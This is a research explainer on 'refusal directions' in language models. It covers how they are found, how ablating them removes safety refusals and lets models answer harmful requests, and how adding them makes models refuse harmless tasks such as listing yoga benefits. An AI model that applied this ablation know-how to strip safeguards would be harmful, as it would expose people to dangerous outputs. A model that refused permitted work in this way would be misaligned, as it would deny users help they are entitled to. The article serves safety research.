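# Refusal-direction attacks on language models: how they work, how often they succeed and how they compare with ablation

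## How a language model comes to refuse, and who can look inside it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn these programs into chat assistants through further training, part of which teaches the assistant to decline certain requests, such as requests to write malware or explain how to build a weapon. This is called refusal. Since 2024, researchers have found that many chat models contain a fairly simple numerical signal that accompanies refusal, and that altering this signal alters refusal. A refusal-direction attack tries to get a harmful request answered by weakening the signal, either through the wording of the input text or by changing the model itself. How often these attacks succeed affects how much people should trust claims that a model is robust.

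### From a request to the first word of the reply

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ask Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku declines because the mixture produces a toxic gas, though it will advertise either product alone. No single word in the request is alarming, so the model has to combine two of them to detect the danger.

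Software splits the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters. It also wraps the request in a chat template, a fixed set of extra tokens that mark where the user's message ends and where the reply should begin. The last token the model processes before replying is therefore part of the template, identical for every request, and is an important place to look inside the model.

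The model then swaps each token for a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that makes a convenient example, the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a second component, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes 4,096 numbers of its own and adds them:

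after attention = before + attention's output

after the layer = after attention + the MLP's output

This running sum is the residual stream, and the list it holds for one token at one layer is an activation. Whatever an early layer adds carries through to later layers unless one of them cancels it out, and so does anything a researcher adds or subtracts partway through.

Attention passes information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the position of "bleach" receives nothing from "ammonia", which comes later, and only the last position has access to the whole input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) calls the last position the "natural locus" for any computation that depends on the full text. After the final layer, the model converts the last position's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one.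 That token is the first word of the reply, or a piece of it. The model appends it to the text and repeats the process to produce the next token.

Haiku's refusals very often start with "I", because Anthropic's fine-tuning taught it to open them with an apology. Lindsey and colleagues could therefore use that token as a stand-in for the initial decision to refuse and trace backwards from it. They estimate that their tracing method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but other work also points to the end of the prompt. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines the token where the template hands over to the reply in four open models. Activations there vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 at positions that carry the content of the request, so the decision seems to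 pass through relatively few dimensions.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open reasoning models in detail and found that whether a model would refuse was mostly settled before this reasoning began. They trained a simple classifier to predict eventual refusal from the activation at the first reasoning token, before any visible reasoning. It scored between 0.84 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the text of the same token did little or no better than chance. Once a model had written about a fifth of its reasoning, the outcome rarely changed.

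### What safety training changes

Training has two broad stages. During pretraining, a model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This second stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, typically by showing it examples of good refusals or by rewarding the better of two replies.

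Post-training has a large effect on how often a model refuses harmful requests. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, gave 100 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The earlier version opened with a refusal phrase 21% of the time and the later one 98% of the time, while neither refused more than 1% of harmless requests. The 21% shows that pretraining alone produces some refusals.

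Post-training leaves much of a model's internal structure unchanged. Du and colleagues mapped where in the network simple facts, such as which country a city is in, influence the answer, and the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher. The internal signal separating true statements from false ones also barely changed, but the refusal signal did change. Reblitz-Richardson reports a similar contrast in OLMo-3, a model whose developer publishes snapshots from throughout training. By the end of pretraining, the representation of moral content had formed, but the refusal signal had only a weak precursor. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that in Haiku, pretraining produces many separate concepts of particular harms, and fine-tuning combines these into general "harmful request" features that trigger a refusal.

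So refusal looks like a comparatively shallow addition made late in training. How shallow probably depends on how the model is trained. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, applied three post-training methods to three models and found that the method, as well as the data, shaped how the model computes refusal. Training on chains of reasoning that justify the safety decision produced a distinct kind of computation in all three models.

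Safety training can also be thin in the sense that it mostly changes how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared the next-token predictions of safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with those of their counterparts without safety training. The differences were much larger over the first few tokens of a reply than later on. The safety-trained models had mostly learned to begin with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the rest of the refusal followed from that opening.

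The rest of a reply doesn't always follow its opening, though. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, sorted 110 harmful requests by how strongly a fine-tuned coding model leaned towards refusing at its first token. Harmful continuations remained common even where that leaning was strong. The opening is good evidence about the decision to refuse, but weaker evidence about the content of the rest of the reply.

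In the cases researchers have checked, models keep much of the knowledge behind the answers they refuse to give. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, asked three open chat models questions that they tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of a given country, and used known jailbreaks (prompts that get past refusal) to extract numerical answers. They then gave each model an innocuous sentence that only named the country, and fitted a linear probe, a very simple predictor that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, to the resulting activations. The probe's predictions for the IQ question correlated with the extracted answers at above 0.8 in every model. Probes fitted to the versions from before post-training sometimes worked on the chat versions too, which suggests that post-training suppressed the expression of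 these associations without removing them.

However, these were social statistics with no agreed right answer, and a single number is much easier to read off an activation than a working procedure is. So the result doesn't show that a model that refuses to explain a dangerous technique could explain it competently.

A model can also fail to answer because it never learned the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove documents on dual-use biology. The models scored poorly on questions about that material and still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining, although they could use the information when it was in the prompt. Suppressing refusal in such a model might produce a willing reply with little usable content. Judges who score willingness would then disagree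 with those who score content about whether the attack had worked.

### Concepts as directions

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across the 4,096 numbers. Multiplying an activation and a direction entry by entry and adding up the products shows how far the activation points along the direction. If the direction has length one, the sum is the projection.

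The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions of this kind. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model processing an input as setting thousands of sliders at once, each along its own direction.

The language of a reply is a harmless example of something a direction can control. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ran pairs of translated sentences through seven models and looked for the direction along which the activations for the two languages differed most clearly. To test whether this direction controlled the language, Srivastav then pushed the activations along it while the model was writing. In a small Qwen model that had been answering in English, a push towards Chinese produced replies that were 99% Chinese characters, compared with 3% for a push of the same size in a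 random direction. The reverse push turned Chinese replies into English ones. The best place in the network to push varied from model to model, and pushing too hard led to repetitive or broken text.

The random push is included because a probe may detect a signal, such as language or harmfulness, in activations that play no part in producing the behaviour. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses that signal.

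A language model can still encode that a request is harmful while less of that information reaches the point where its reply begins. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks chat models through further training on harmless data, which is known to weaken refusal as a side effect. A probe fixed before this training still separated harmful from harmless requests at the tokens of the request itself. But in a set of runs that ended with weakened refusal, the probe kept a median of only 45% of its separation at the last token of the template, just before the reply, and compliance with harmful requests rose by 22 percentage points.

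Measuring the drop in an internal signal can't replace counting harmful answers, because a given loss of signal did not always lead to the same rise in compliance. Five fine-tuned versions of Gemma kept only 42 to 50% of the separation, yet their compliance rose by at most 8 points. Versions of another model kept 57 to 76% but lost more of their refusal.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form is false, since language models represent the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weak form has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because failing to find a direction for one concept in one model doesn't rule out directions for other concepts or in other models. Lee and colleagues conclude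 that such a claim has a definite meaning only for a stated model, place in the network, definition of the concept and set of test data. In one of their examples, which used a model trained on the board game Othello, probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99%. The information was in a direction, but the researchers had first probed for the wrong concept. The definition of the concept matters for refusal too, because "harmful", "refused" and "the sort of thing this model was trained to refuse" are easy to confuse.

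### Who can look inside

What someone can do with such a signal depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into black-box (send queries, see outputs), grey-box (a limited view of internals such as activations or token probabilities) and white-box (full access, including the ability to fine-tune). Someone who sees only outputs can vary the prompt and compare the replies. Someone who can see activations can measure the refusal signal directly and, if the interface permits changes, alter it while the model runs. Someone who has the weights, the stored numbers that define the model, can make the change permanent and share the altered model. Editing refusal out of a model, popularly called abliteration, requires access to the weights.

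An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, so every user has all three. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can switch off any filter that ships with the model, nobody can monitor use centrally, and no one can recall the copies. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o too sycophantic, the company went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the document released with the models, acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune them past their refusals and that the company could not then revoke access.

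When a provider offers a model as a service, the weights stay on its machines and customers normally see only the replies. The provider can also screen requests and replies with separate classifiers, and can patch the model when something goes wrong. But some services let customers fine-tune a model without holding its weights, and researchers have weakened safeguards that way. Even professional evaluators often see only the replies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to the internals of leading systems as "highly limited".

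Most of the public evidence about how refusal works inside a model therefore comes from open-weight models, many of them fairly small. Anthropic's study of its own Haiku is an exception. Using an attack that only changes the text requires no special access, so anyone can try one on either open-weight or closed models.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that erasing one direction from a model's activations, the refusal direction, was enough to stop 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters from refusing most harmful requests. If refusal depends on such a simple signal, how easily can someone suppress it, particularly with text alone, and does the model then give a harmful answer?

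## How a refusal direction is found and tested

To find a refusal direction, researchers run two groups of requests through the model, typically harmful ones that it refuses and harmless ones that it answers, and record the activations near the end of each prompt. A direction along which the two groups differ is a candidate. To test whether the model relies on it to refuse, they then have to change the activations along that direction and see whether the replies change.

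### From two groups of activations to one direction

The simplest method averages each group and subtracts:

difference in means = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a vector with as many entries as an activation. Dividing this vector by its length, which is the distance between the two averages, gives a unit vector that points from the harmless average towards the harmful one.

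Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the average is (4, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 1) for harmless ones. The difference in means is (4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 4, gives the unit direction (1, 0). The second entry is zero because the averages differ only in the first number.

Now take a new request with the activation (3, 2). Its projection is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3, closer to the harmful average of 4 than to the harmless average of 0. Subtracting that component gives (3, 2) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 2). The first number has gone to zero and the second hasn't moved. This operation is directional ablation:

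new activation = old activation − projection × unit direction

Adding the direction does the opposite. Adding the full difference of (4, 0) to a typical harmless request at (0, 1) moves it to (4, 1), the position of the average harmful request.

The arithmetic is the same with 4,096 numbers, and directional ablation changes only the component along the direction. The harmless average along that direction is not always zero. If the harmful average were (5, 1) and the harmless average were (1, 1), the difference would still be (4, 0), but ablation would set the first number to 0 for every request, which is below the harmless average of 1.

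The main alternative to taking the difference in means is to train a linear probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe classifies a request as harmful if a weighted sum of its activations exceeds a threshold. The probe's weights also form a direction, but it may differ from the difference in means, which depends only on each group's average activations, because training adjusts the weights to classify the examples as well as possible.

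*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a simple way for the difference in means and a probe's weights to point in different directions. In the running example, suppose a request's formality, which is unrelated to harm, also shifts activations along (1, 1), upwards for some requests in each group and downwards for others. The shifts cancel in the averages, so the difference in means is still (4, 0). But the two groups now overlap on the first number. A harmless request shifted by (3, 3) has a first number of 3, while a harmful one shifted by (−3, −3) has a first number of 1. A probe can still separate the groups perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first, which cancels formality and gives 3 for every harmful request and −1 for every harmless one. The probe's weights are (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the direction in which harm moves the activations.

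Marks and Tegmark compared probes with differences in means in Llama 2 models, using simple true and false statements. Both methods classified the statements about equally well. They then shifted the activations of false statements along each direction and scored the effect from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model labelled the statement true as confidently as it would a true statement). With directions built from statements about cities, the probe scored 0.13 and the difference in means 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference in means had almost no advantage, scoring 0.58 to the probe's 0.55. Arditi and colleagues cite this work in support of using the difference in means, although it tested truth rather than refusal.

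### Reading a signal and causing a behaviour

A probe that separates harmful requests from harmless ones shows at most that the activations contain enough information to tell them apart. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, gave nine open models questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China and matched control questions, then trained probes to distinguish the two. Every probe scored 100%, but so did probes trained to distinguish food from technology and, in Qwen3-8B, most probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With 48 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, some flat boundary will separate almost any two groups of points.

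Testing probes on topics they weren't trained on is much more informative. When Frank trained probes on five sensitive topics and tested them on a sixth, their accuracy averaged between 94 and 100% across eight models, while shuffled labels gave roughly chance accuracy in a similar held-out test. So these models represented political sensitivity in general. But this representation didn't always lead to a refusal. The held-out score for GLM-Z1-9B was 100%, yet the model answered all 32 questions on these subjects in English and refused some only when asked in Chinese.

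Harmful requests in standard datasets tend to be worded similarly, which is another problem for probes meant to detect them. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that such probes rely heavily on instruction phrasing and trigger words, and that they distinguish malicious from benign text poorly once the researchers control for these patterns.

A probe can also be accurate and still have almost no influence on the model's output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted directions to people's birth years in Llama 2 7B. For the causal test, they took the activation for someone born in, say, the 1920s, replaced its component along the direction with the value for someone born in the 1980s, and checked which decade the model then predicted. They compared three directions:

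| How they fitted the direction | Error in reading birth year | Error in predicted decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Fitted to the outcome of the swap itself | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The methods rank in the opposite order on swapping as on reading accuracy. The ordinary probe read birth years best, but swapping along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as leaving the model unchanged. Emneby and colleagues measured reading accuracy on the same data they used for fitting, which inflates the ordinary probe's score but doesn't affect the swap result.

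The cause lies in how an ordinary probe (here, one fitted by least squares) sets its weights. Along each independent axis of the data,

weight = covariance with the target ÷ variance of the activations

Covariance measures how closely movement along the axis goes together with birth year, and variance measures how much the activations move along it. The axis's weight is its covariance divided by its variance, so a covariance of 2 and a variance of 4 give a weight of 0.5. An axis along which activations barely move, with an accidental covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001, gets a weight of 10. Such axes can dominate the probe's direction even if they make no difference to the output. The penalty keeps their weights small by adding a constant to the variance before dividing. As the penalty grows without limit, the direction comes to depend on covariance alone, which with two groups makes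 it the same as the difference in means.

A direction that affects behaviour can still include features that contribute little to that effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truthfulness probe for Gemma 2 9B whose direction was already known to influence the model, and broke it down into smaller features. Only 2 of the 16 features that the probe weighted most were also among the 16 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked highly on both measures flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. If refusal directions are similar, some of what ablation removes may have nothing to do with refusing.

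### The causal test

The case that a direction affects refusal rests on three predictions.

Removing the direction should stop the model from refusing harmful requests. If refusals continue, the model can refuse without it. But an end to refusals is ambiguous by itself, because a model so badly damaged that it writes gibberish doesn't refuse either.

Adding the direction should make the model refuse harmless requests. If the model fluently refuses a request it would normally answer, damage to the model is an unlikely cause. Results may not hold when the direction is added at a different strength. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates at various strengths for several refusal-related directions. Refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the gap between them closed at high strengths.

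A random direction should do neither. Without this control, a change in refusal could be a side effect of disturbing the model at all.

If all three predictions hold, moving activations along this direction changes refusal in this model. This doesn't rule out other directions with the same effect, and later studies have found several.

Arditi and colleagues ran the original removal and addition experiments on 13 models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the smallest with 1.8 billion parameters. They computed a difference in means at many places in each network, then tested these candidates to find one direction per model that reduced refusal when removed and produced it when added, while changing little else. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) adopts this kind of selection as the standard for such work and acknowledges that its own probe, selected by correlation,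 falls short of it. Picking the best of many candidates could exaggerate the effect, but Arditi and colleagues kept the instructions used for selection out of the final tests.

The removal test used 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, from fraud to disinformation. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusal rates in every model family. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase dropped from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate safety classifier labeled safe dropped from 97% to 15%.

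The 1% and 15% figures differ because a model can comply with a request without giving a harmful answer. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an altered Llama 3 70B offered to help but then explained that the Earth is round, so its response was neither a refusal nor harmful.

The addition test used 100 harmless instructions. One was to list three benefits of yoga for physical health. Gemma 7B normally listed benefits such as improved flexibility and strength and reduced back pain. With the direction added, it refused because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also refused to list some verbs in the present continuous, on the grounds that this would be illegal and unethical.

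These replies are good evidence that the direction does more than damage the model. Gemma stayed on the subject and gave a grammatical refusal with a reason, though the reason was absurd. Ablation also probably does not simply block certain words, because an altered Llama 3 8B could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when Arditi and colleagues asked it to, although it no longer used such sentences to turn down harmful requests.

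Their models date from 2024 or earlier and do not write out reasoning before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) repeats the removal test on four models that do. Its two groups are prompts that the models consistently refused and prompts that they consistently answered. Ablating the direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, but the direction was harder to separate from their general capabilities than in the earlier chat models.

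### What random directions do

Arditi and colleagues did not report a random-direction control for these experiments, so that part of the case rests on later work.

In thousands of dimensions, unlike in two, a random direction almost never points much the same way as the refusal direction, so it can serve as a control. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, the typical overlap between a fixed direction and a random one is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, or roughly 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies refusals alongside cases where a model declines because a question is ambiguous or beyond its knowledge, measured overlaps of around 0.02 or less in Qwen3-4B. Pushing along random directions produced no clear, systematic change in how often the model declined, although this control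 was a single run.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) provides a more demanding comparison in eight models. The researchers first added wording that made the models refuse more often. Pushing against each model's own refusal-related direction then reversed 41% to 92% of the increase. Pushing along it on the original text raised refusal by 4 to 39 percentage points, while pushes of the same size along random directions changed refusal by at most 2 points. Because a model may be far more sensitive to some directions than to others, the researchers also enlarged the random pushes until they altered the model's predictions on harmless text as much as the real direction did. Even then, the random pushes affected refusal less than the real direction did in every model.

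*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that ablating as many as ten random directions did not change the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B. This is a fairly weak control, because an activation usually has only a very small component along any one random direction. However, in the smallest model in the study, Qwen3 1.7B, ablating random directions raised the attack success rate from 0.22 to 0.45. A fall in refusal after ablation is therefore weaker evidence for a refusal direction in a very small model, unless the researchers also report the effect of ablating random directions in that model.

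A vector added to a model's activations can change behaviour through its size alone if it is large enough. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), three random directions had no effect when added at moderate strength, but one of them partly suppressed refusal when the added vector was larger than the activation itself.

The random-direction results support the claim that refusal depends on which direction the activations move, at least for moderate pushes in models with several billion parameters.

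### Refusal, harm or topic

A direction can pass the causal test and still have a misleading name. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe the effect of changing the direction. They write that its meaning remains unclear, and that it could represent "harm" or "danger" or may have no straightforward interpretation.

Their method could not show whether a difference between the groups reflected harm, refusal or something else that went along with both. Before computing the averages, they discarded harmful instructions that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse, so every remaining harmful example was also one that the model would probably refuse.

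Their comparison with base models, the versions from before chat training, makes it plausible that the direction represents harm. In four base models, activations already pointed along the corresponding chat model's direction on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. Base models rarely refuse, so the direction probably represented something about the request that safety training later connected to refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found only a weak precursor of the refusal signal in OLMo-3 at the end of pretraining, which suggests that the result varies between models or depends on how one measures it.

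Marks and Tegmark found a similar puzzle with truth. They built one direction by comparing likely and unlikely continuations of text that had nothing to do with facts. Shifting activations along it still substantially changed the 13-billion-parameter model's true-or-false answers, with a score of 0.70 for turning false into true. Likelihood and truth were closely correlated in the test set, which may explain the effect. An intervention can have the expected effect even when researchers build the direction from a different concept.

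Topic is a particularly awkward confounder. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks refusal and the second tracks whether the text is about computers. The harmful examples are all about hacking, and their activations average (4, 3). The harmless ones are about cooking and average (0, 0). The difference in means is then (4, 3). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.8, 0.6), which mixes refusal with computing.

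Ablating this direction from a typical hacking request turns (4, 3) into (0, 0), which removes all of its refusal signal. But an innocent question about laptops at (0, 3) has a projection of 1.8 onto the direction, although the model would never refuse it. A harmful request about food at (4, 0) becomes (1.44, −1.92), which keeps more than a third of its refusal signal. Anyone who tested only on hacking requests would wrongly conclude that they had found the refusal direction. If the harmless examples had also been about computers and averaged (0, 3), the topic would have cancelled and the difference would have been (4, 0).

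In Frank's experiments on political refusals, ablating a direction built from questions about Tiananmen took Qwen3-8B's refusal of such questions from about 100% to zero. Ablating a direction built from eight sensitive topics reduced refusals across a broader set of questions only from 23.6% to about 18%. Ablation also led Qwen to describe the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, in 39% of replies across a range of strengths. Ablating a general safety direction in Qwen never had this effect, nor did ablating the political direction in three other models. The political direction in Qwen therefore seems to have carried knowledge of the topic as well as the tendency to refuse questions about it.

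Arditi and colleagues' direction is less exposed to this problem because their harmful examples came from many categories. But their harmless examples were everyday tasks, such as analysing the grammar of a sentence or describing the benefits of going to college, so the two groups still differed in how sensitive their subjects were. The yoga reply is evidence that the direction represents more than subject matter. A direction that represented only crime or danger as a subject might have made Gemma write about the dangers of yoga, but it wouldn't obviously have made the model decline to answer.

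In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for topic by writing 213 sets of four requests, with the same topic and format within each set. One request is harmful or otherwise against policy, one asks about something the model can't know, and the other two are minimally edited versions of these that the model should answer. For example, a request for a person's phone number may be acceptable or not depending on whose number it is. The researchers kept only the sets on which all six test models refused the first two requests and answered the other two.

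Adding the resulting directions to requests that the models would normally accept generally raised refusal. The effect was strongest in a version of Llama further trained to refuse, moderate in Qwen and smaller in Gemma. Topic can't easily explain the increase, because it was the same on both sides of each comparison. These results cover only the addition half of the test, though, and their unevenness means that a matched direction may influence some models much more than others.

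In that comparison, the directions for safety refusals and for "I don't know" refusals overlapped by 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where the overlap was greatest. Their shared part promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret" and suppressed words such as "yes" and "sure". Much of a safety-refusal direction therefore seems to represent declining in general.

Directions found from topic-matched examples do not always work. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) reports that they had no effect on refusal in one model with 2 billion parameters. This leaves open how much of a direction's effect in a given model comes from subject matter, though a failure in one small model doesn't overturn the positive results in larger ones. Measuring the influence of subject matter requires tests on harmful requests about new topics and harmless requests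 about the original ones.

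## Whether refusal depends on one direction or several

Arditi and colleagues call the direction they found in each model "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". This could mean that changing that one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off, that no other direction has this effect, or that the model represents harm along that direction. Their experiments, which removed and added one direction per model, mainly test whether one direction is enough. Other directions could pass the same tests, whether or not they are related to harm.

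### When one direction is enough

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested whether more directions give better control. They built sets of one, two, three and five directions from harmful and harmless requests in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and counted an intervention as successful only if the reply stayed coherent. One direction was nearly as good as five at making the models refuse harmless requests, and it was enough to suppress refusals of harmful ones. Of the three ways they tried to build the directions, all worked in Qwen and two worked in Llama, so each model had more than one direction that worked.

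They also told the models to refuse everything, including harmless requests such as comparing nuclear fission with fusion. Removing the safety directions did little to stop these refusals. Sets of up to five new directions, built to stop them, did not work reliably either. Removing these sets had little effect in Llama and damaged the replies in Qwen. The method may be partly responsible, because the researchers built the new directions from the text of refusing and helpful replies, not from the requests alone. The single-direction result still holds for refusals that come from safety training, but it may not extend to every way a model can decline.

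Removing one direction can also leave some refusals of harmful requests in place. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing it cut these refusals from 68% to 20%. The remaining refusals could come from a second mechanism or from an imprecise estimate of the direction. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused overlapped with answered requests along this direction, so the direction doesn't seem to explain those wrongful refusals.

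### Cones of refusal directions

Averaging two groups of activations yields one direction, so it can't show whether others exist. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for others in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Their method started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step until it passed both halves of the causal test, while changing the model's answers to harmless requests as little as possible.

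They then looked for regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. For example, the two-dimensional cone between the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains every direction with no negative entries, such as (0.8, 0.6). It excludes (−1, 0), which would weaken refusal if (1, 0) strengthens it. A cone counts as a refusal cone only if the directions inside it work as well as those at its edges.

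Wollschläger and colleagues report refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested 256 directions sampled from each cone. However, the weakest directions became less effective as the cone's dimension grew, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped significantly beyond four dimensions.

A cone contains infinitely many directions, but they are all blends of a few, and its size depends on how weak an effect researchers will accept, so five is not a count of refusal mechanisms. The search also used the same target replies for every direction, which the researchers acknowledge may have limited its ability to find fully distinct mechanisms.

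### Why directions at right angles can interact

Removing one direction from an activation doesn't change the directions at right angles to it. In an activation of two numbers, for example, removing the direction (1, 0) sets the first number to 0 and leaves the second as it was. But the removal can still affect the second number in later layers, because each layer uses the whole activation to compute what it adds. Suppose the next layer adds the first number to the second whenever the first is positive. An activation of (3, 0) then becomes (3, 3). If someone removes the first number beforehand, the layer receives (0, 0) and the second number stays at 0.

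Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in real models. They found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means. Removing either direction made the activations in later layers point less strongly along the other.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that removing one direction not change how strongly the activations point along the other at any layer examined. They trained for this property and found several directions that barely affected one another and still suppressed refusal significantly better than random directions. Each further direction tended to be less effective, either because the search became harder or because the model had few such directions left to find.

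This is strong evidence that the tested models have more than one refusal direction, but weaker evidence that they have several complete refusal mechanisms, because two signals that don't affect each other can still feed into the same later step.

### Why removing one of several can stop refusal

If a model has several refusal directions, it might seem that it should go on refusing after someone removes one of them. Whether it does depends on how the model combines the signals. Suppose a harmful request produces 3 units of signal along direction A and 3 along direction B, while a harmless one produces none. One model might refuse when the total exceeds 5, and another when either signal exceeds 2:

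| Intervention | Model that needs a total above 5 | Model that needs either signal above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None, harmful request | Refuses | Refuses |
| Remove A, harmful request | Answers | Refuses |
| Remove B, harmful request | Answers | Refuses |
| Add 6 units of A, harmless request | Refuses | Refuses |

Adding a direction gives the same result in both models, so only removing one can distinguish them. The chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied behave more like the model in which refusal depends on the directions' combined total, since removing one direction stopped most refusals. Having several directions doesn't make refusal more robust in such a model, because losing any one of them can be enough to stop it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method meant to produce the other arrangement, in which each direction can trigger refusal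 by itself.

The example also reconciles two results that seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues found that an intervention needs only one direction for reliable control, while Wollschläger and colleagues found that several different directions work. Both results hold in the model that needs a total, because any one of several directions is enough to control it.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) describes refusal as redundant, based on four models. Two methods for selecting the most relevant 1% of neurons shared only 3 to 6% of their selections, yet either set was enough to install refusal. Like the last row of the table, this result shows that there are many ways to produce a refusal, but not whether a model would still refuse if one of them were removed.

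A direction can also work simply because it overlaps with the one the model relies on. If the overlap is *c*, then

share of the signal left after removal = 1 − *c*²

Removing a direction that has an overlap of 0.7 with the refusal direction leaves about half of the signal, which might be too little for a refusal. With an overlap of 0.5, three quarters remains. A poor overlap matters less when adding a direction, because the strength can be adjusted. A push of 10 units along a direction with an overlap of 0.5 moves the signal by 5 units, and a push of 20 moves it by 10. Rough estimates of a single direction should therefore all work when added with enough strength, but their results should vary when they are removed.

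### Eleven kinds of refusal

The study with the widest range of refusals, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026), compared directions built from 11 sets of requests in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen 7B model. Some sets covered hate speech, crime and other safety topics. Others contained questions with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities, or harmless requests that sound harmful. In Gemma, the directions typically overlapped by 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to right angles. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for missing information or missing abilities.

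Despite these differences, adding almost any of the directions had much the same effect. On the test set, each unmodified model refused exactly half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, every direction raised both refusal rates above 90%. The share of requests handled correctly stayed close to 50% in all three models, so steering made them refuse more without making them better at choosing what to refuse. Rates near 100% could hide differences between the directions, but the researchers report the same trade-off at weaker steering strengths. The direction for incomplete questions was a partial exception, raising the rates to only 65 to 70% in Llama and leaving them at about 50% in Qwen.

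Removing directions gave much less uniform results. On a common pool of requests that the models had refused, removing a direction built from a single category stopped 0 to 14% of refusals in Gemma, 14 to 39% in Llama, and 1 to 74% in Qwen. Removing a direction built from all 11 categories stopped 70 to 87%, depending on the model. The categories therefore seem to share a substantial component that is poorly estimated from examples of just one category.

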